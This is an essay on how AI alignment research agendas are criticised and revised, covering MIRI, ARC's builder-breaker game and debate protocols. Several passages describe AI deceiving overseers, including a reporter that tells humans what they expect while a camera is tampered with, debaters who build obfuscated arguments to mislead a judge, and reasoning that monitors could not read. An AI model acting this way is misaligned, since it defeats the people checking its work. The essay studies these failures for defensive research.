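# Self-critique and adversarial review of research agendas in AI alignment

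## Research agendas in alignment and how they are criticised

AI alignment is the effort to get AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend, including when a system is more capable than the people checking its work. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, defines that field as any technical work that tries to keep future AI systems from doing large unintended harm. The boundary between alignment and other safety work is blurry. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities is safety work, but it doesn't make the model behave better.

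Much alignment work falls into research agendas that a person or team pursues over years. An agenda consists of a problem, a proposed way to solve it, and the reasons for thinking that approach will work. People in the field usually call these reasons a "theory of change".

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a fairly simple example. It addresses the risk that a capable system could produce work that looks fine to its supervisors while it pursues some other end. Many language models write out intermediate steps, their "chain of thought", before they answer. A person or a second model would read these steps and flag signs of deception before any harm follows. The approach relies on the steps carrying readable information about what the model is going to do. Arb Research's entry adds that the text must reflect the model's actual reasoning, and must keep doing so under pressure from training. In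 2023 an earlier version of the agenda was called "externalised reasoning oversight", and the outputs on record for that year measured this faithfulness.

A critic can dispute any of the three parts. One critic might say the real danger is people misusing an obedient model, so the agenda addresses the wrong problem. Another might accept the problem but doubt that a monitor could keep up with a cleverer system. A third might say that the evidence of faithfulness comes from models too weak to support strong conclusions about later ones.

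Some organisations never state the reasons for their agendas, which makes the agendas hard to criticise. A critic has to reconstruct the plan first, and its owners can always answer that the reconstruction is wrong. In a 2023 survey of live agendas, a researcher writing as Gavin estimated that about 1,000 people worked on the most common approach, which uses feedback to nudge a trained model towards better outputs. He had to supply the assumptions behind it himself, including that progress would be smooth and that deception would be hard for models without practice, because he had not seen any of the organisations involved state them. Two years later, Arb Research listed OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and pointed to one employee's personal views.

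### Why agendas are hard to judge

Alignment researchers often cannot settle disputes between rival agendas by experiment, as most sciences eventually do, because many agendas concern systems that nobody has built yet. They can test today's models, but how much those tests reveal about a later, more capable system depends on how similar the two will be, which is one of the questions researchers disagree about most. The most optimistic researchers think a method that works on current models will probably work on their successors. The most pessimistic think success now is almost no evidence of success later, because a system that can outwit its overseers would behave differently from one that cannot.

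The philosopher of science Helen Longino describes the general form of this difficulty in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996). She argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, so people with different assumptions can take the same data as evidence for different hypotheses. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she gives the example of a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour, which is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who already assumes that hormones regulate such processes rather than merely accompany them. Similarly, two researchers can agree on every result of a successful monitoring experiment on a current model and still disagree about whether the agenda will work, because their background assumptions differ.

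An alignment team can therefore publish good results for years without finding out whether its agenda is sound, because it may not learn whether results of that kind would matter for the systems it worries about. An engineer, by comparison, need not worry much about the assumptions behind a bridge's design once the bridge stands up.

Feedback is also slow compared with how long an agenda lasts. Gavin recalled that when he entered the field, people warned him it was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it had no settled problems or methods. He wrote that the active agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since. At that rate, many plans will end before anyone builds the systems that would have tested them.

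His survey was an attempt to at least keep track of the agendas. It indexed every one he could find that one or more people had recently worked on. Most entries gave a one-sentence summary, a theory of change, some names, a staffing estimate, recent outputs, known critiques and funders. He complained that existing maps were out of date and that the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why", or of what researchers had abandoned and why, and what they had merely renamed. Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on their map, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, and likewise said that no good source of the kind existed.

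When nobody records why a team dropped an agenda, a newcomer cannot tell whether a critic refuted it, the money ran out, or the only person working on it took another job, and may well start it again.

Gavin's lists of critiques also suggest that scrutiny was patchy. He listed seven critiques of ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer everything a neural network computes, which had perhaps 80 people working on it. He listed five for shard theory, which models an AI's values as a collection of separate learned influences and had about four people. For the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on cooperation between future AI systems and had an estimated 15 people, he left the list of critiques blank. That may only mean that he found none, and he warned that the survey probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. Still, size alone did not determine which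 agendas attracted critics.

The survey has since become annual, and the 2025 edition partly addresses the original complaint by also tracking work that "didn't pan out". Each entry received only about two hours of work. After publication, a commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the survey, pointed out that a language model appeared to have invented the titles of the company's listed outputs. The listed critique of the company's work also appeared to be invented, and its link was a placeholder.

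This kind of checking, by whichever reader happens to notice a problem, is normal in alignment. Much of the argument takes place on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion for alignment researchers. Posts there appear without formal refereeing, and critics respond in the comments or in posts of their own. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a post by people planning a peer-reviewed journal for the field, says that this feedback is very fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny. But it describes the feedback overall as "extremely uneven and illegible", and says that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. Academic institutions regard such reviewing as informal, so experts get little for doing it.

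The founders have an obvious interest in finding fault with the system they want to supplement, though Gavin's patchy lists fit their description reasonably well. *An alignment journal coming soon* proposes instead to pay reviewers, attribute the reviews, and have reviewers write a synthesis of each paper as an abstract. A later post, *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, includes biographies of Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who works on AI safety at OpenAI.

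### Four practices

Experiments are often indecisive and referees are scarce, so researchers have turned to other ways of finding faults in an agenda. Four of these methods are common enough to need definitions, and people easily confuse each with a similar, more familiar one.

A self-critique is a public statement by an agenda's own authors of how the agenda could fail or has failed. It resembles the limitations paragraph of a scientific paper, which qualifies a result by noting, for example, that the sample was small or that the experiment used only one model. But a self-critique describes a weakness in the plan that, if real, may mean the plan is not worth pursuing. For example, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which studies game theory for AI systems, submitted this self-critique to Gavin's survey: "our theory of change is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

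The next practice combines cruxes with pre-registration. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a disputed claim or decision. Pre-registration means recording a prediction, and the test for it, before anyone knows the result. The crux gives researchers a question worth testing, and the written prediction makes it harder for them to decide afterwards that they expected the result all along. A team working on chain-of-thought monitoring might plan to plant misleading hints in a thousand questions and write down beforehand that it will stop treating monitoring as its main safeguard if the model's reasoning mentions the hint in fewer than half the cases where the hint changed its answer.

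A bet resembles the hypothetical team's commitment in that bettors also fix the question and terms in advance, and the money gives them a reason to think carefully. But the team has committed itself to a decision, which a bettor need not do. People can bet on questions that have no bearing on their work, and a loser can pay and continue with the same agenda.

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people who disagree design a single test of their disagreement and settle beforehand which results would count against whom. In a debate, by contrast, opponents need to agree on little more than the topic, because they choose their own evidence and the audience decides who did better. Designing the test is likely to be the hard part in alignment, because opponents who start from different background assumptions will tend to read the same result differently.

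An external critique is a published argument against an agenda by someone who does not work on it. A referee report is also an outsider's assessment, but an editor commissions it, usually in confidence, and authors must respond to it to get published. Nobody has to answer an external critique. External critiques are also usually wider in scope, since a referee judges one paper and a critic can address the whole programme behind it. The planned alignment journal would blur this distinction somewhat, because its reviewers would sign their reviews.

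### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

Any of these practices can go on for years without improving what a field believes. Longino asks what has to be true of a community for criticism to improve its beliefs. She starts with the background assumptions that scientists mostly take for granted without stating. The best way to expose these is criticism from people with a different point of view, which she argues works only under four conditions.

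The community needs recognised public venues for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions. Lee and Schunn, writing on social bias and its remedies, give journals and conferences as examples. Alignment has plenty of places to post a criticism, but the journal founders complain that expert attention there is unevenly spread.

Criticism must also receive uptake. In a single exchange, this means a response that engages the content of the criticism. An organisation that invites critics in and thanks them, but never addresses what they said, has provided only a venue. Longino requires more of the community as a whole, whose beliefs must change over time in response to critical discussion. Lee and Schunn count new data, reasons and arguments as part of uptake, alongside modified beliefs. An author who answers a critique in detail but keeps the original plan can therefore be doing what Longino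 wants.

The third condition is shared standards, which critics and their targets both recognise and can appeal to. These standards oblige researchers to address relevant criticism, but not complaints unrelated to the community's goals. The standards are themselves open to criticism. Alignment research probably meets this condition least well. People who disagree about whether experiments on current models are informative at all have no common standard for judging most of what they argue about. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) tries to supply one, with written norms that include pre-registration and keeping claims in proportion to evidence. It builds on forum essays by Nora Ammann, who deliberately stopped short of setting formal norms. It is unclear whether researchers will adopt any such code.

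Finally, Longino requires what she later called tempered equality of intellectual authority. Agreement must come from critical discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, not from political or economic power. The equality is "tempered" because she does not think everyone deserves equal authority on every question, whatever their training or record. Participants can also lose their standing if they fail to engage or to respond to criticism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025). This rule seems to apply equally to a prominent researcher who ignores objections and to a critic who repeats an objection without reading the replies.

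Longino points out that even in a community that meets all four conditions, assumptions shared by every member escape criticism, and may become more entrenched because they seem to have survived it. Her remedy is contact with other communities. For practical reasons, Gavin did not seek out work by academics who do not describe their work as alignment, though they are some of the people best placed to question the assumptions that alignment researchers share.

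Researchers need not abandon an agenda whenever someone finds a gap in it. Longino says that a community can keep an assumption that a critic has shown to lack firm support, unless it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's other commitments. The community must still acknowledge that the assumption could be wrong and give up any excess confidence in it.

Some formal work also suggests that a field can converge too fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes network models by Kevin Zollman in which communities where everyone hears from everyone else sometimes settle permanently on the wrong hypothesis. Sparsely connected communities take longer but are more likely to reach the right one. Zollman suggests that something like this led medical researchers to drop the bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers too early. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner later found that the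 effect disappears if the models have more members or larger differences between the options. The result is therefore fragile, but it may apply to alignment, which is a fairly small field with options that are hard to tell apart.

### From a reply to a change of direction

The table below ranks responses to criticism by how far they go. The examples in the right-hand column are replies to a hypothetical critic who has shown that models' written reasoning often leaves out what determined the answer.

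| Response | What the agenda's authors do | In the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Publish nothing on the point | The team carries on as before |
| Reply | Argue back, or concede in words, and leave their claims as they were | A post argues that the omissions occur mainly on easy questions |
| Revised claim | Change what they say the agenda shows or can achieve | The team now says that monitoring catches some deception, where it used to say most |
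| Revised plan | Change what they intend to do next | The team decides to work on making reasoning faithful before it relies on monitors |
| Moved resources | Shift people, money or time from one line of work to another | Half the team moves to studying the model's internal activity |

Only a revised plan or moved resources counts as a change of direction. A revised claim can be honest and important, and by Longino's reasoning it is sometimes all that a critic can fairly ask for, but everyone goes on doing the same work. Replies and revised claims also take so little effort that an author might offer them as signalling, to influence what others believe about the author. The scale measures how far a response went, not whether it was right, so a team that changes direction in response to a bad critique scores higher than a team that correctly stands its ground.

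It is harder to establish that a critique caused a change. There are four checks worth making.

1. The critique came first. Publication dates are only a rough guide, because a critic may have been making the same argument in private for months, and a team may have decided on its change long before announcing it.
2. The change answers the content of the critique. If the critic said that the monitors were too weak and the team responded by changing the subject of its research altogether, the connection needs some explaining.
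3. Rival causes are weaker. New experimental results, lost funding, departing staff and a general shift of interest in the field can all redirect an agenda.
4. The authors say so. This is useful testimony but fallible, since people sometimes credit a critic out of politeness and sometimes leave one out.

OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to be ready to align an automated researcher of roughly human ability, which would then help with the rest of the alignment problem. In 2023 Gavin put the team at about 30 people, with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured, worth around $100 million, and listed seven critiques of the plan. In 2025 Arb Research recorded that the team had no named successor. The critiques came before the team ended, but the dates alone do not show that they caused it to end.

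The other checks count against the critiques having caused the change. The idea of having AI systems do alignment work outlived the team and has its own category in Arb Research's survey, so the change does not look like a response to objections to that idea. The departure of senior staff is a strong alternative explanation. Jan Leike, whom Gavin had listed among the team's leading names, appears under Anthropic in the 2025 survey. Without a statement from OpenAI that the critiques influenced the decision, there is little basis for crediting them with it.

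## Agendas that publish their own failure modes

Researchers can criticise their own agenda at several stages. When they announce it, they can list what might go wrong. During the daily work, they can test every proposal by searching for counterexamples. After months or years, they can report that the work failed.

A list of risks is the easiest of these critiques to produce, because researchers can write it before they know which risks are real. A counterexample can show that a proposal fails, but usually does so before anyone has invested much in it. Researchers write a failure report after the money has been spent, when some of them may have built their reputations on the idea.

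### Risks listed at launch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that has worked on alignment since about 2003. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), a post mostly in the voice of MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, introduced a programme begun in 2017. Its staff wanted to find new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains modern neural networks. Soares added little beyond some broad themes and the fact that the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, and he said that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

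Most results would now stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Soares worried that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction its reporters had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

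Soares then listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and would do less to speed up other people's work. Donors would have less information to base their decisions on, and keeping secrets would create social and logistical problems. He expected the combined drawbacks to be substantial. He wrote that MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruitment, that he was not very worried about slowing outsiders down, and that MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks in full.

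This list is frank, but it is mostly about the secrecy rather than the research. Soares conceded that MIRI could support its claims of progress mainly with abstract arguments, and only weakly with demonstrations. He did not name any result, or absence of results, that would lead MIRI to stop, and he wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to die out soon. On the scale of responses, this is close to a reply, because MIRI acknowledged the drawbacks, promised to reduce one of them, and went ahead.

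Authors in other fields also admit weaknesses without letting them affect much else. In *All that glitters isn't gold* (2013), ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues examined 300 biomedical papers from 2007 and found that 27% mentioned no limitations. The rest mentioned a median of three. Only 5% of the papers mentioned a limitation in the abstract, the part most people read.

A later study by Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019) used software to compare 446 reports of randomised trials before and after peer review. The average number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from about 2.5 to 3.9, but the amount of hedging barely changed. Reviewers seem able to get authors to acknowledge more limitations without getting them to soften their claims. However, the software could not assess whether a claim was already cautious enough, so some authors may have had no need to soften theirs.

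### The builder and the breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group Paul Christiano founded in 2021, made fault-finding part of its method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the method by applying it to a problem about an imaginary vault.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery that is too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must contain information about the tampering, but nobody can get that information from the video. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train an add-on, the reporter,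 that would use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

They looked for a way to train it by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation in which it would fail. The builder must then either show that the situation is implausible or propose something else. One researcher can play both roles. The first round went like this:

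1. The builder proposes training the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. With luck, the reporter will go on answering truthfully in hard cases.
2. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people represent the world differently. Each uses a Bayes net, which is a network of variables with probabilities connecting them, but the variables are not the same.
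3. The builder describes the reporter they want in that situation. The predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while people think of places like "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A good reporter would find the diamond's coordinates and translate them into the human terms.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead. It works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.
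5. The builder looks for a reason why training would favour the good reporter, and fails to find one. People are right about the easy cases, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally well. When a cleverer plan fools the camera, the bad reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

The breaker wins, and the builder has to come up with a new method. The breaker only had to describe a possible case in which the model gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the right information, without showing that this failure was likely.

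Christiano and colleagues then tried to collect better training data, in three more rounds.

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| One person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person. The reporter trains on the operator's answers. | A reporter could reason with human concepts better than the second person does, and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. |
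| AI assistants first teach people as much as possible about how the world works. | Training assistants that can explain everything the vault's AI has learned might take far more computing power than training the vault's AI did. |
| A search finds the set of concepts that best predicts the video, and people adopt it. | The best set might have no concept of a diamond, so people could not use it to answer the question. |

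In these rounds the builder could assume away any other difficulties with a method, for example by assuming that the AI assistants were honest. The proposals still failed, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough. They turned to regularisation, which means changing the training so that it favours truthful reporters over others that score equally well. This counts as a revised plan on the scale of responses, although the original plan had taken little more than thought.

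The game is also limited as a form of self-critique. A breaker can attack any proposal, but not the rule that a single conceivable failure is enough to reject it. This rule is what Longino calls a background assumption, and it may well exclude methods that would work in practice. Christiano and colleagues defend it by arguing that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also think they can make faster progress on simple imaginary cases than on messy experiments. Someone who disagrees with either claim would have to argue outside the game.

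The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take part by offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new proposals. It reported evaluating 30 proposals from 25 people and awarding $70,000 to eight of them. It also published counterexamples to several ideas from other researchers, but ARC staff still decided which counterexamples were good enough.

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to either solving the problem or understanding why it was so difficult. It is hard to imagine a year's work that would clearly have missed this target. ARC later adopted a more mathematical agenda, which some of its former staff have criticised.

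### A flaw that neither debater can find

Christiano had already helped find a serious fault in one of his own earlier proposals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. When a task is too complicated for the judge to assess directly, the debaters break it into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check. For example, a dispute about a large piece of software might come down to which version of a library the company is running, which the judge can settle without reading the rest of the code.

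Two years later, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which people played the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat at first, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous claim early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let opponents question a saved copy of the debater, which would not know how the argument had developed since. But Barnes and Christiano also found a tactic they could not stop, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

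A small example is an argument about whether 91 is a prime number. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, then dividing 2 to the power of 90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 is not prime, although the test does not reveal what its factors are. A dishonest debater who wants to defend the wrong answer can make two claims:

- No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
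- No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

If both claims were true, 91 would be prime, because any number below 100 that is not prime has a factor below 10. The honest debater knows from the test that one of the claims must be false, and with a number this small can easily try each possibility and find 7. Barnes and Christiano's own example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to factor it in a reasonable time. The honest debater can then say that at least one of the claims is false, but not which.

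The judge could pick one of the claims and ask the dishonest debater to divide it again. If each division splits a claim in two, ten rounds lead to one of 1,024 small claims. If only one of these is false, a judge who chooses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Almost every claim the judge could check will therefore be true, which makes the argument hard to distinguish from a sound one of the same size, where every claim is true. The dishonest debater can also accuse the sound argument of containing a flaw that is too hard to find, and the judge will have trouble telling this accusation from the honest debater's accusation against the dishonest argument.

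Barnes and Christiano were worried mainly because debaters could build obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they had been studying. They did not expect the prime number example alone to defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000, so the argument almost certainly rests on a false claim, though the debater does not know which one. The honest arguments were no easier to assess. Two examples had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour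 the honest side.

Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. Barnes and Christiano added evidence that people could exploit it regularly in ordinary language. They had previously hoped that debate could verify any conclusion that had a human-readable argument, however long. They now called this hope "overly optimistic" and thought that judges could trust only arguments small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. This is a revised claim on the scale of responses.

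### What debate researchers did next

Christiano moved on to the vault problem, where he assumed that methods like debate worked perfectly and asked what would still go wrong. The obfuscated arguments problem may not have caused this change of direction. Christiano and colleagues explain that he had explored the obstacles to debate and thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if researchers overcame those obstacles.

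Irving kept working on debate, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which he wrote with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, instead of breaking it down as they go. In the software example, the programmer would have to supply documentation that already answered every plausible objection. An honest debater can win under these rules without unlimited computing power, but the judge loses the main benefit of the original proposal, which was that nobody had to produce the full argument.

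*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the step-by-step breakdown and gave the two debaters different jobs. The prover proposes an answer and splits it into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true, but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains a reward proportional to the estimator's error if it gets the direction right, and loses the same amount if it gets it wrong. In the last round, a human judges whether the subclaim is true. In earlier rounds, the reward depends on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

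Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and challenges the 90% as too low. If a human judges that subclaim immediately, the prover gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, the prover gains nothing from obfuscation, and the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw.

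If all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, the prover gains 0.1 every time. But if the argument needs a hundred subclaims, all of them true, the estimator can still assume that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. An honest prover then gains only 0.01. As an argument depends on more steps, an honest prover gains hardly more than one who obfuscates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by limiting which arguments can win. They call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. In their example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and ρ is 4 if two-thirds of the studies show this. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ is q. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1),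 where d is the depth of the breakdown, so with a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5 the guarantee is only 1/4,096. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits have to be small.

The protocol will therefore reject some correct arguments because they are too unstable. It should not accept false ones, since an honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable. For a safety method, rejecting correct arguments is probably better than accepting false ones. But these theorems are about idealised players, and to use them a developer would need training that brings real models close to the equilibrium the theory describes.

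This is a fairly clear case of self-critique changing what researchers did. The new protocol addresses exactly the problem that the 2020 post had already described, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this was their purpose. It is hard to think of another reason for redesigning debate this way. It counts as a revised plan on the scale because the design of the protocol changed.

Barnes, who had helped to pose the problem, commented under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that the technical work had really impressed her, and she and Irving discussed it at some length. But the main theorem turned out to contain an error. The original definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim conditional on the others, when it should have used each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who were not among the original authors, found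 and fixed the mistake, and their names are on the revised version of July 2026. This counts as a revised claim on the scale.

The 2025 theory paper on debate also points out a gap in its own work. One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, but the paper gives no way to verify that the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* attempts to formalise this gap, and its author says they do not work on debate. An outsider would have had much more trouble finding the weak point if the paper had not labelled it.

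The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used the weaknesses of debate to decide what to study. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) breaks the safety claim a developer would want to make into the smaller claims it depends on. A full safety case would also have to address "defeaters", or reasons to doubt one of those claims. The AISI researchers concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and that developers would need much better ones before relying on it. Writing the sketch gave them ideas for further research, which became the basis of the alignment section of AISI's research agenda. This is closest to a revised plan, although it shaped a new agenda more than it changed an old one.

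*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment researchers for borrowing the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers tend to use one to justify a system after they have built it. The criticism seems less fair to the debate sketch, which identified missing research before anyone could rely on its argument.

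### Reporting that the work failed

MIRI's undisclosed programme was its main research effort for about three years. In December 2019 the institute reported steady progress but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, partly because they were moving too slowly given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive.

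Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments. The institute spent about the next two years looking for better plans. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, it changed its strategy in 2023 and now expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had been more receptive to their warnings than they expected.

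MIRI therefore reached the top of the scale and moved resources without any external critique of the technical work, which outsiders had not seen. After the failure, Soares wrote that MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from the rest of the field.

It is less clear what the rest of the field could learn from the announcement. Soares said he was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject itself was difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. Another team would need to know which, since a better team might succeed with the same idea if MIRI had made mistakes in the work, but nobody should try it again if the theory was flawed. Because MIRI had not published the details, nobody else could help Soares work out the answer.

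The announcement was still somewhat useful. Outsiders learned that two people who knew the work well had given up on it as their main hope, and anyone attracted to similar themes could at least write to MIRI before starting. Barnes and Christiano's post was much more useful because it included the arguments that had defeated their judges and a method for making more. Other researchers then spent years designing protocols against that specific problem. Interpretability researchers who later published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's activity into readable parts, likewise gave others something they could check.

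Donors were still asking MIRI for details five years later. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one person asked for a list of outputs and costs, and then which projects had failed and what those failures showed about the team. An employee, speaking personally, replied that secrecy was not the main reason MIRI published no exhaustive list, and that the institute wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one. The employee also said that a research push "of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. These dates do not match the programme that began in 2017, so it is unclear whether this was the same failure. As Soares had predicted in 2018, donors found the work harder to judge.

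Psychologists have tried to make detailed admissions of failure more normal. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited researchers to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own published findings, if they accepted responsibility for a problem with the theory or methods. Rohrer and colleagues (2021) published 13 of these statements. They also surveyed 316 researchers, 44% of whom said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Of those, only 17% said their loss of confidence was a matter of public record.

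The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general. The percentages also concern single findings, and the end of a whole agenda is harder to hide because the people working on it have to find something else to do. But if alignment researchers resemble the psychologists in the survey, many of them have privately stopped believing in work that newcomers are still reading and building on. MIRI's announcement left out almost everything a successor would want to know, but most failed projects probably leave behind even less.

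## Criticism by former staff of the Alignment Research Center

ARC's later agenda tries to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does. David Matolcsi worked on it for about 15 months and left in January 2025 because he doubted that it would succeed. He published his reasons in a series that year, with ARC's support. The series is technically an external critique, since he had stopped working on the agenda, but he had discussed many of the obstacles with colleagues while at ARC and still wrote "we" when he meant ARC.

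### Estimates that assume independence

A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, is an estimate that treats things as independent until someone finds a reason to revise it. For example, a quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6. If these properties were independent, 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 of whole numbers would have both. The true share is 1/12, because a number with either property must be even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6. Assuming independence only among even numbers gives the correct estimate, which is a sixth of even numbers, or 1/12 of all whole numbers.

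ARC wants to estimate a neural network's behaviour in a similar way. A network calculates in layers, each turning the previous layer's numbers into new ones. ARC might first treat the numbers in a layer as independent and use the network's weights to estimate what the next layer will typically contain. If that estimate is badly wrong, something must be making some of the numbers rise and fall together, much as evenness connects divisibility by 4 with divisibility by 6. For ARC, an explanation is a set of reasons why the numbers vary together. It could be as large as the network, and no human would have to understand it, because a computer would use it to make predictions.

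This only works if the reasons exist. ARC relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses π as an example. If 11% of its digits were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, there ought to be some explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

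Developers usually estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it on many inputs and counting. This works badly for rare disasters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Testers would need about 10^18 random inputs to see it once. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply them.

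### The risk that ARC named itself

Christiano set out an early version of the plan in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. It had three steps:

1. Define mathematically what counts as an explanation.
2. Find explanations of a model's important behaviours that are specific enough to distinguish, say, a real person in front of a camera from a faked picture of one.
3. Check whether a particular instance of the behaviour happened for the reason in the explanation or for some other reason.

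He thought all three were very difficult but expected significant progress on the first and third within six months. He had no simple argument that the second was feasible, and called it "a natural candidate for the main technical risk".

He did tentatively argue that once researchers have a formal definition of an explanation, finding one becomes a search problem, and that if explanations are no larger than models, a search might find them while the model trains. He then attacked this argument himself, following the builder-breaker method. The rules of the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, fit into about 200 bits, but the reason for some regularity in it might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can therefore be larger than the system it explains. He responded that such a pattern matters only if it often appears by chance, in which case a search with as much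 computing power as the simulation should also find it.

Christiano also asked whether ARC was playing a "shell game", solving the easier steps and moving the whole difficulty of alignment into the second step. His main answer was that a well-defined search problem would still be progress, because much of the trouble with alignment is that nobody can define what they want. He wrote that ARC should move towards experiments if a complete solution proved clearly impossible, which is a real but demanding condition for changing direction. As a self-critique, the post is more useful than the drawbacks MIRI listed in 2018, because it identifies the part of the research most likely to fail.

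His forecast for the other steps now looks too optimistic. Michael Winer wrote in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had managed to turn the third step into a well-defined conjecture, and that he could not begin to say how it would work. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", its word for the kind of reasoning it wants.

### Matolcsi's objections

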